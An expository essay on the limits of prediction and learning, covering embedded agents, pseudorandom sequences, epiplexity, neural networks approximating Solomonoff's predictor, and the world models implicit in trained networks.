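If the world drifts, an agent tracking it cannot reduce its error below some minimum. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) studies the balance between responding to change and averaging out noise. Suppose a quantity takes random steps with variance 0.01, and each reading of it has noise with variance 1. An agent moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reading. Its long-run squared error is about 0.50 if the fraction is 0.01, because it responds too slowly, and about 0.34 if the fraction is 0.5, because it follows the noise. A fraction of 0.1 gives about 0.095, close to the minimum. More data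 cannot lower that minimum, because old readings go out of date. If the agent gave all past readings equal weight, its error would keep growing.

### An agent made of cells

Most studies of small agents impose a memory limit from outside. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its world. The paper's environments can run any program and follow the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have built a universal Turing machine inside it.

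An embedded agent in such a world is an automaton that occupies a finite patch of cells. Some cells hold its input, some its output and the rest its internal state. One function chooses the output from the input and state, and another updates the state. The grid's rule computes both functions. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that this agent faces a standard problem in reinforcement learning (learning from the results of one's actions), in which the learner sees only part of a world with infinitely many possible states.

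Because the patch is finite, the agent has only finitely many internal states. Three cells of internal state give it eight states, so on constant input its behaviour must start repeating within eight steps. A larger agent can do more, but at any size there are patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. So the world could be too complex for the agent, though its actual surroundings may not be, since most of an infinite grid may be blank.

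Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. They define it as

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour),

where behaviour means the agent's inputs and outputs over some period. An agent that prints only ones scores close to zero, because its future is simple. An agent that prints coin tosses also scores close to zero, because the past does not help to predict them. To score highly, its future has to be complex and yet predictable from its past. The aim is explicitly not an accurate model of the world.

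They argue that the agent's capacity limits its interactivity, because the automaton is a program that generates the agent's behaviour. The argument works when the agent observes only its own outputs. But their definition also counts inputs, and an environment could repeatedly feed even a tiny agent the same random million-bit string. The string is complex and predictable from past inputs, so interactivity would be about a million bits, far above the agent's capacity. The bound therefore needs a restriction on the inputs.

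### Linear and ReLU networks

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent has a policy, which chooses its actions, and a predictor, which forecasts a weighted sum of future actions. The researchers simulate the next ten actions twice, once with the predictor frozen and once with it learning as it goes. They train the policy to maximize the frozen predictor's total squared error minus the learning predictor's, so it should produce actions that are hard to predict now but easy to learn.

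In these experiments, the agent's only input is its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, because there is no outside world. Lewandowski and colleagues compare two kinds of policy network. A deep linear network applies several layers of multiplication and addition, which together make a single linear function. A ReLU network also sets negative numbers to zero between layers, so it can represent far more functions.

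The deep linear network kept its score up. Its actions looked like a wave that kept changing shape, so a linear predictor could follow them over short stretches but had to keep learning. Extra width raised the score slightly, and extra depth raised it a lot. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable pattern.

The comparison does not show that linear networks are generally better at continual learning. The predictor was linear in every case, which may favour a policy that produces linear patterns. Lewandowski and colleagues also note that training through ten steps of a four-layer network is like training a 40-layer network, and that the resulting instability could partly explain the collapse.

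### Whether the objective already requires learning

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that seeks interactivity is "suboptimal if it stops learning". For the predictor in the experiments, this follows from how the score is defined. The score is the advantage of a learning predictor over a frozen one, so a predictor that stops learning is identical to the frozen one and would score zero in any world, however small or simple.

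They argue that if the policy stops changing, the actions follow a fixed rule and the predictor could converge on it, after which learning would bring no further advantage. But a predictor may be too small to converge. The ring of black and white positions also followed fixed rules, and the agent whose memory held one number kept gaining from revising its predictions for as long as it ran.

In the proof for automata in general, an agent counts as having stopped learning only when its internal state never changes again. Few people would use "learning" so broadly. A music box changes state with every note, although it plays the same tune forever. If the tune is a random string of 1,000 bits, the box learns nothing, yet its interactivity over a full cycle is about 1,000 bits, close to the maximum its memory allows.

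The ring and the games of Go are therefore better evidence for the big world hypothesis. Koop scored her agents by log loss and by games won. Neither measure is defined in terms of learning, so a fixed solution could have scored better.

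## A pseudorandom sequence, simple to generate and too costly to predict

Koop's agents gained from tracking because they had too little memory to hold a map. A learner with plenty of memory can still fail for lack of time, for example when it tries to predict the output of a pseudorandom generator. Such a generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design, which encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

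Suppose the generator's program takes 2,000 bits and its seed is 128 secret random bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is then at most 2,128 bits, however long the output runs, so Solomonoff's predictor has a total log loss of at most 2,128 bits. If the predictor always guesses the more likely bit, each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to the loss, so it makes at most 2,128 wrong guesses ever. A learner limited to feasible computation would make about 500,000 in the first million bits.

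That figure depends on the assumption that the generator is secure. A generator is secure if no polynomial-time program can tell its output from coin tosses noticeably better than chance. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no such program can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. The formal definition lets the seed grow without limit. For a fixed seed of 128 bits, the assumption is that no method of prediction is much faster than trying the seeds one by one.

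No one has proved that any generator is secure. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, an October 2026 survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, lists whether secure cryptography is possible among the unresolved questions of computer science.

### Trying every seed

Suppose the learner knows the generator's program but not the seed. It can run the generator on every possible seed and discard those whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far. Each observed bit should eliminate about half of the remaining wrong seeds. Once the learner has seen 20 more bits than the seed contains, the chance that any wrong seed survives is about one in a million. If none survives, the learner can predict the rest of the sequence exactly.

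| Length of seed | Output needed to identify it | Time to try every seed, at a trillion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 60 bits | 1.1 seconds |
| 64 bits | 84 bits | 7 months |
| 80 bits | 100 bits | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | 148 bits | 11 billion billion years |

The search needs little data, since 148 bits is less than 20 typed characters. It also needs little memory, only enough for a counter as long as the seed, the observed bits and running the generator. Both requirements grow in step with the seed's length, while the time doubles with each bit added to the seed. Even a billion machines would need 11 billion years for a 128-bit seed. More data would not help, because a feasible learner that had seen a billion bits would still be guessing the next one.

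Other sources are hard to predict for different reasons. Predicting a random million-bit string that repeats forever takes almost no time but requires a million bits of memory. The ornithologist from whom a demon hides a white raven lacks data, and no amount of memory or time would make up for that.

Anyone who has the seed can store the whole sequence in 128 bits and quickly rebuild it. Everyone else knows that such a short description exists but cannot feasibly find it. So a sequence can be highly compressible without being learnable.

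### Universal induction with a time limit

An obvious response is to build a time limit into Solomonoff's theory. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Unlike K, it is computable, because an algorithm can run every candidate program for t steps. Levin's version, written Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length instead of setting a fixed limit, so doubling the running time increases Kt as much as adding one bit to the program.

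The pseudorandom sequence is not complex by either measure. The generator runs quickly, so K^t is still at most 2,128 bits once t is large enough for the generator to print the output. Both measures limit how long a short program can run, but the sequence is hard to predict because the short program is hard to find.

Levin also devised a way to search for such programs. In phase i, Levin search runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Shorter programs get more time, but every program eventually gets as much as it needs. If p solves the problem in t steps, the search takes at most t × 2^|p| steps in total, up to a small constant factor. So if a fast method of breaking the generator exists, Levin search will find one and be slower by only a constant factor. But for a method that takes 1,000 bits to write down, that constant is about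 2^1000.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior changes the prior weights instead. It rests on the postulate in *The New AI* that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute is at most inversely proportional to t. In a variant from *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), a program p that takes t steps to produce the data gets the weight 2^(−|p|)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that this variant's predictions approach the true probabilities, on average over time, for any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

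That guarantee covers the pseudorandom sequence. If the generator prints a million bits in a billion steps, dividing by t adds only about 30 bits to the limit on total log loss. Someone who could compute the speed prior's predictions would therefore make very few errors. But computing them in full means running every program for every length of time, which *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes as "somewhat impractical". If the generator is secure, there is no fast way to compute the predictions, because such a method would break the generator.

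The speed prior is computable, so Putnam's construction still yields a sequence it fails to predict, but that sequence must be very slow to compute. The speed prior gives the sequence's first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n). By dominance, it also gives them a probability of at least 2^(−|p|)/t, where p is a program that prints them in t steps. So t must be at least 2^(n−|p|), a lower bound that doubles with each additional bit.

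Hutter's AIXItl applies strict limits to an agent that acts as well as predicts. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision, but itself takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per decision. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, that is about 10^33 steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40 million years for each action, and a machine twice as fast could raise l by only one bit. AIXItl uses vastly more time than the programs it is compared with, whereas a bounded-optimal program has to run on the machine it is judged on.

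### Dividing data into structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that does treat the generator's output as random for an observer with limited time. Let X be the data, regarded as a random string of n bits. The observer may use any program P that, within T(n) steps, can calculate the probability of any n-bit string and can also generate samples. The best such program P* minimizes

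|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected log loss on the data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy. The first measures the structure that is worth putting in a model, and the second measures what still looks random.

For example, 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time take 1,000 bits to encode under a fair-coin model. A slightly longer program that includes the bias reduces this to an expected 469 bits. The epiplexity is the length of that program, which is short, and the time-bounded entropy is about 469 bits.

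Let X be the first million bits from the generator, with the seed chosen at random. For an observer with enough time to try every seed, the best program contains the generator and leaves only 128 bits of entropy. For an observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has entropy close to the full million bits and epiplexity close to a constant. This observer can predict the bits little better than a program that treats them as fair coin tosses.

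The result depends on averaging over seeds, because P* must be chosen before the seed. For one particular output, a program with the correct seed built in would count as the best model even if no one could find it. This is because the definition counts the computation needed to run a model but not the computation needed to find it. The experiments are closer to a learner's real situation because they also count the time spent training a neural network.

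Their simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is about zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. A more rigorous method usually gave values several times smaller but ranked the datasets in a similar order.

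### How computation creates information

In Shannon's theory, no fixed calculation can increase the entropy of its input. Similarly, the Kolmogorov complexity of a function's output is at most that of its input plus the length of the program for the function, up to a constant. By these measures, a million pseudorandom bits contain no more information than the seed and the generator.

For an observer with limited time, the same calculation turns 128 bits of randomness into almost a million. This can happen because recovering the seed from the output is much harder than running the generator. If a short, fast program could recover the seed, the observer could undo the expansion, and the calculation would have created very little information.

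The generator creates nothing but apparent randomness, while other calculations also create structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with elementary cellular automata, which resemble the Game of Life but use a single row of cells, each with two neighbours. They trained networks to take the starting colours of a row of 64 cells and predict its colours 48 steps later, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

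| Rule | Apparent randomness | Structure learned | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | loss soon stopped falling |
| 30 | at its maximum | almost none | no progress |
| 54 | medium | high | loss fell slowly and kept falling |

The three programs are almost the same length and run for the same number of steps, but one produces a simple pattern, one produces noise, and one produces output that a network can keep learning about.

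Another experiment is a small version of the search for the seed. The researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid the first h cells of the starting row from the network. The final loss was h bits, the lowest possible, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with the network running the rule on all 2^h possible starting rows and eliminating those that don't match the output seen so far. A network could do this for a few hidden cells, but not for 128.

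Estimated epiplexity rose as the network had to infer more hidden cells, because it was learning a method of inference that the program generating the data did not contain. Finzi and colleagues compare this to an example from AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to work backwards from the clues.

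The order of the data can matter for the same reason. They trained networks on chess games written with either the moves first or the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, but working out the moves from the final position is hard. With enough computation, putting the position first gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks trained with the position first solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

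### A model longer than the true law

A learner with limited computing time may do best with a model more complicated than the truth. Rule 54 fits in a few lines of code, but applying it step by step takes time. Small patterns in its rows move and collide in regular ways, so a network that learns these regularities can skip the intermediate steps.

Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked through the intermediate rows. On small compute budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity at first rose with the budget. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the short rule itself and had enough compute to apply it.

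So as a learner's budget grows, its best model can move away from the true law in length and content before reaching it, even while its predictions keep improving. Finzi and colleagues expect such a sudden drop to be unusual. They think more computation will generally reveal more structure when the data are natural and the budgets realistic.

They also compared natural datasets, using networks of up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was effectively random for the networks, mostly the exact values of pixels. Text also ranked first and images last in estimates for a trillion tokens and 10^25 operations. This may help explain why training on text transfers to so many other tasks, although epiplexity measures only how much structure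 a network absorbs, not whether that structure is useful for a given task.

The theory only partly supports these measurements. The estimates depend on the networks and training methods used, and another kind of program might find structure that these networks miss. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits of data, this lower bound is on the order of 20 bits, far less than the experiments suggest for natural data.

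### Estimating compressibility well enough to predict

A program could break the generator by recognizing compressible strings, even if it couldn't find their short descriptions. For a string of 10,000 bits, K^t is at most 2,128 if the string came from the generator, whereas K is at least 9,980 in all but about one case in a million if it came from coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Even a rough estimate of compressibility would therefore distinguish the two sources.

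Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, proved that such an estimator would also make universal prediction feasible. They assume that a randomized program takes any n-bit string x and any time limit t and, with high probability, returns a number between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n), where O(log n) means some fixed multiple of log n. The program must work on every string and run in time polynomial in n and t.

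If this holds, one algorithm can predict the output of every randomized program of at most s bits that runs within t steps, and the algorithm takes time polynomial in t. Each prediction is a probability distribution for the next symbol. In at least a fraction 1 − δ of cases, averaged over rounds and possible histories, the predicted probability of every event is within ε of the true one. This takes at most about s × n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is now the number of bits in each symbol.

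The predictor uses a time-limited form of Solomonoff's mixture, in which the universal machine stops after t steps. It has to sample what the machine would print next, given the history so far. The known sampling method takes time exponential in the history's computational depth, which is roughly the difference in length between its shortest description that runs quickly and its shortest description of any kind. For some sequences this depth is close to s, so sampling could take about 2^s steps.

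Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this by cutting the history into blocks. The algorithm treats the completed blocks as background information and samples only within the current one. Each block's depth is measured given the earlier blocks. Under their assumption, these depths add up to at most the depth of the whole history plus a logarithmic term for each block. Once there are enough blocks, most are shallow, so the algorithm can sample from them quickly.

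Hirahara and Nanashima show that even a learner with unlimited computing time must observe a number of rounds at least proportional to s/ε² + s/δ. Halving the permitted error ε makes the first term four times as large.

The theorem does not show that prediction and estimation are equivalent. Goldberg and colleagues explain that efficient universal prediction would rule out one-way functions, and that without one-way functions some program would estimate K^t correctly for most strings. The theorem requires an estimator that is correct for every string. If secure generators exist, both the estimator and the universal predictor are impossible.

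Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without relying on any unproven assumption, that a source's single bits can be efficiently predicted to any fixed accuracy exactly when the source can be compressed block by block. The code for each short block may use all the earlier blocks and must decode in polynomial time, and the expected total length of the codes may exceed the source's entropy by only a small fraction of the length of the data. They give a family of algorithms that includes a successful predictor for every source that some efficient algorithm can predict to that accuracy.

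The generator's output does not meet this condition. Someone who knows the seed can encode a million bits of it in 2,128 bits. But if we divide the output into blocks of 20 bits, a feasible code needs about 20 bits per block, because it cannot work out the seed from the earlier blocks, and stating the seed would take 128 bits. The 50,000 blocks therefore take about a million bits to encode, although the entropy of the source is 128 bits.

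## Neural networks that predict well with a wrong model

If secure generators exist, no feasible program can predict every source that a short, fast program can generate. Yet neural networks predict text, board games and planetary orbits very well. Training on log loss over many sources pushes a network toward the mixture predictor for those sources. But a network can match that mixture very closely on average and still have a badly wrong model of a particular source.

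### How training produces a mixture

A neural network computes its predictions using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Suppose that each training sequence comes from a source picked at random, and that the source ν has probability w of being picked. The chance that a sequence x turns up in training is then the sum of w ν(x) over all the sources, which is the mixture's probability ξ(x). As Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, explain, the average log loss of a network ρ on such data is

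H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ),

where H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, a loss that no predictor can avoid. The second term vanishes only when the network matches the mixture, so the best possible network is the Bayesian mixture predictor, although no one has programmed it to use Bayes' rule.

Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time. The best network gives heads a probability of 50% on the first toss, 68% after one head and 76% after two. Its parameters don't change between tosses. During training it learned a procedure for learning from the current sequence, an ability known as in-context learning.

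### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues used this fact to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They generated training data by running random programs on universal Turing machines, limiting the programs' length and running time. Random bits are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so the data roughly follow Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that such data can teach networks general strategies for prediction.

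They compared several kinds of network, including the Transformer, the design behind most language models. According to *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), Transformers often did best on sequences no longer than those in training, but often did worst on longer ones. This may be because these Transformers labelled each position with a fixed code, and the training sequences never used the codes for positions beyond 256.

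Even a perfectly trained network of this kind would be a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which the network does no better than guessing. Young cites Sterkenburg's conclusion that no computable approximation can keep the ideal predictor's optimality. This conclusion doesn't settle how much of the guarantee a network close to the ideal would keep.

### The cost of a small approximation error

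Li and Teng answer this question for any mixture. Suppose that the network's average log loss is within η bits of the best possible, so that D(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η. In an environment with prior weight w, its expected total squared error is then at most

1.097 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w),

where 1.097 is the value of e ln 2/(e − 1). The total includes the error in every symbol's probability, as in Hutter's version of the convergence theorem. The corresponding bound for the exact mixture is 0.693 × log₂(1/w).

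The new term, η/w, can be very large. Sequences from this environment make up a share w of the training data, so if all the network's extra loss falls on them, it averages η/w bits per sequence. The table shows the bounds for η = 0.001.

| Prior weight of the environment | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for a network within 0.001 bits of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁵ (1 in 32) | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ (1 in 1,024) | 6.9 | 12 |
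| 2⁻²⁰ (1 in a million) | 14 | 1,170 |
| 2⁻³⁰ (1 in a billion) | 21 | 1.2 million |

Li and Teng prove that errors this large can occur by constructing a network that fails only after a rare opening. In their construction, the environment always produces the same sequence of bits, and the mixture gives probability q to some opening stretch of it. The network copies the mixture's predictions everywhere, except that for N steps after this opening it gives each bit a probability of one half. Each of these guesses adds at most 1 bit of loss, and the opening has probability q under the mixture. The change therefore adds at most qN bits to the average loss, so if η bits of extra loss are allowed, the network can make about η/q such guesses.

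The opening always occurs in the environment itself, and each guess adds 1/2 to the total squared error. If q is 2⁻²⁰ and η is 0.001, the network can make 1,048 guesses, for a total squared error of 524. For Solomonoff's mixture, Li and Teng find infinitely many environments with an opening whose probability q is within a constant factor of w, so no general bound can improve on η/w by more than a constant factor.

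If we average over environments in proportion to their prior weights, however, the network's error exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, or about 0.0007. If the environment in the example has a weight of about one in a million, its error of 524 adds only about 0.0005 to the average. A test that samples tasks in the same proportions as the training data would almost certainly miss the failure.

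Training on more data from a rare environment lowers the bound. If the environment's share of the training data rises from one in a million to 1%, and the network again comes within 0.001 bits of the new mixture, the bound falls from about 1,170 to about 7. Training on the square of each sequence's log loss would also help with rare environments, because it replaces η/w with its square root, but it adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

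The choice of universal machine also matters more for a network than for the ideal predictor. If we train on programs for one machine and test on programs for another, and an interpreter between them takes c bits, the upper bound on average extra error includes a term of order 4ᶜη. With an interpreter of only 10 bits and η = 0.001, 4ᶜη is about 1,000.

No computable network can stay within a finite η of Solomonoff's full mixture on endless sequences. If one did, its total squared error would be finite in every computable environment. But one of those environments produces the network's diagonal sequence, on which its squared error is at least 1/2 at every step. The theorem is still useful for sequences up to a fixed length, because its proof treats each length separately.

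Li and Teng also prove that, for networks trained on a finite sample, the extra error due to the sample's size shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. However, the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all 20-bit sequences are possible, the guarantee is of little use until there are more than half a trillion training sequences.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor?

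Language models train mostly on human writing, not on the output of random programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that training on log loss cannot by itself turn a language model into Solomonoff's predictor. Log loss rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training data but does not favour short programs. On this view, a language model is a lossy compressor that stores approximate statistics of its data. More computation can make those statistics more accurate but does not change the principle by which the model predicts.

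They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits from a set of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, which resembles Laplace's rule and predicts from symbol counts alone. By dominance, a mixture that gives this rule a weight of one tenth can lose at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits more than the rule. After 24 symbols, the best language model had lost 4.5 bits more than the rule, the median model 36.5 bits more and the worst 128 bits more.

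These gaps alone do not rule out a universal mixture, because one defined on another machine could give the rule a much smaller weight. Over 256 symbols, the gaps of the three best models settled at between 7 and 13 bits, as would the gap of a mixture that gave the rule a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. The other models kept falling further behind. This is stronger evidence against a universal mixture, because the gap of a mixture containing the rule cannot grow without limit, but 256 symbols cannot show what would happen in the long run.

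The argument about log loss is sound and is consistent with Li and Teng's account. Training leads toward a mixture whose weights reflect how often each source appears in the data. Those weights will resemble Solomonoff's if the data come from random programs, but they need not if the data are human writing. Zenil and colleagues are more hopeful about systems that also build and test explicit programs or equations. They include Fable and Astra, two systems from frontier developers, in this group.

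### A taxi network with a false map

A low average loss doesn't show what model a network has formed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with routes through Manhattan, where the true model is the street map. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The networks were trained without the map, on sequences that each gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east".

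The researchers trained Transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths between two points, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, and random walks. All the networks gave valid routes for at least 96% of new pairs of points, and the one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The next turn to which they gave the highest probability was legal almost every time. A simple readout of each network's internal state identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

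A network with the right map should also allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Vafa and colleagues checked this on pairs of such routes, counting a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

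| Training routes | Pairs treated alike | Valid routes without detours | With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | With a 10% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To test whether random errors could explain this, the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

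The paired-route test is strict, because a pair fails if the network gives even one wrong continuation a probability above 1%. The network trained on random walks failed half of these tests, yet it handled detours far better than the other networks. Its model was wrong in places but still good enough for most journeys.

The difference between the networks fits Li and Teng's result. Shortest paths contain very few wrong turns, so a network that predicts badly after one incurs little training loss, whereas random walks contain many. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the network trained on altered street lengths had about 14 times as much data as the one trained on true shortest paths and handled detours no better.

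Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example of how little a test of legal moves can reveal. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it stores nothing about the board. So a program can be right about legal moves nearly all the time and have learned almost nothing, even though one that predicted every legal move exactly would have the complete rules.

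### A network trained on orbits

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of data about the planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of variation the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already used Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to predict the remaining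 forces, but this one predicted them poorly.

In a larger test, the researchers trained the network on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that the network's predictions followed. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

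Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks learn only the distinctions their training requires. In the board game Othello, two different boards can allow the same next moves. When the researchers took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the current board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one.

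*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, traces much of the orbit result to the original network's design. That network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own list of numbers, initially random, so it had to learn which intervals were next to each other. In the trained network, the best linear readout of a planet's coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. A network needs accurate positions to calculate the distances on which the force depends.

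Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They used a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions the network received.

| Past positions visible | R² for reading off the force | R² for reading off the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
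| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network learned something like Kepler's ellipses when given a long history, and something closer to Newton's forces when given a short one. The first result partly justifies the original network's approach, because an ellipse exactly describes a single planet's path. The model is wrong only when used elsewhere, for example to predict the motion of three bodies that pull on one another.

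The second result follows partly from the set-up. To predict a planet's third position from only two, a network has to calculate how much the path bends, and over short steps the force determines the bend. A linear readout also shows only that a quantity is present in the network, not that the network uses it. Still, the comparison shows that better predictions need not come from more physical insight. The networks given more of the past predicted better because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two.

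### Why a capable agent must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have an accurate model of its world to achieve a wide enough range of goals, although these experiments might suggest that a system can do well without one. They define a world model as the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after each action.

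Their proof shows how to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with some probability p. We ask it to bet on how many times the door will open in 100 pushes, by pressing a left button for "at most k" or a right button for "more than k", and then to push the door 100 times. It achieves its goal if it wins the bet. A competent robot will press the right button when k is low and the left button when k is high. If it switches when k is about 30, p is about 0.3. We can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome, without looking inside the robot.

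If the robot can handle goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in each probability p is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 when n is 101 and 0.0068 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 101, the permitted error is about 0.0015, or 15 times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. An agent that pursues only immediate goals may need no model at all. To have the best chance of opening a door now, it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that no one can recover anything useful about the probabilities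 from such an agent.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the whole state and must not choose at random. It must also meet the standard of success on every goal up to the given length, although the proof uses only a small subset of these goals.

### Agents that see only part of the world

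Several papers in 2026 relaxed these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allowed agents to choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. Without this limit, a robot could toss a coin to decide which button to press, achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. We could ask the robot to choose between three openings in a row and ten failures in a row, and vary the two numbers. The error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

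The same paper extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state. Even a blind robot must know how often the door opens to bet well. After placing a bet, it can move at random until it has pushed the door 100 times, since there is no time limit. It might achieve its goal without ever knowing that it had. The result holds because the goals refer to the door itself. If they referred only to what the robot observed, a robot that always observed the same thing could achieve every possible goal without any model.

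Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies partial observation by having agents bet on what they will observe. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets about the future. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet badly after at least one of them. An agent that rarely bets badly must therefore have different memories after the two. Nayebi measures success as an average over tasks, so the agent may fail at some of them.

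A single bet shows only whether the agent thinks an event is more likely than not. The best bet is the same whether the event's probability is 60% or 90%. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this with K different lotteries. The average squared error is then at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is now the agent's average shortfall. With ten lotteries and a shortfall of 1%, the typical error is at most 0.15.

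In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav study environments that restart from time to time, so that an investigator can recreate a situation and query the agent again. They show that recreating the situation only approximately adds little error and greatly reduces the number of attempts needed.

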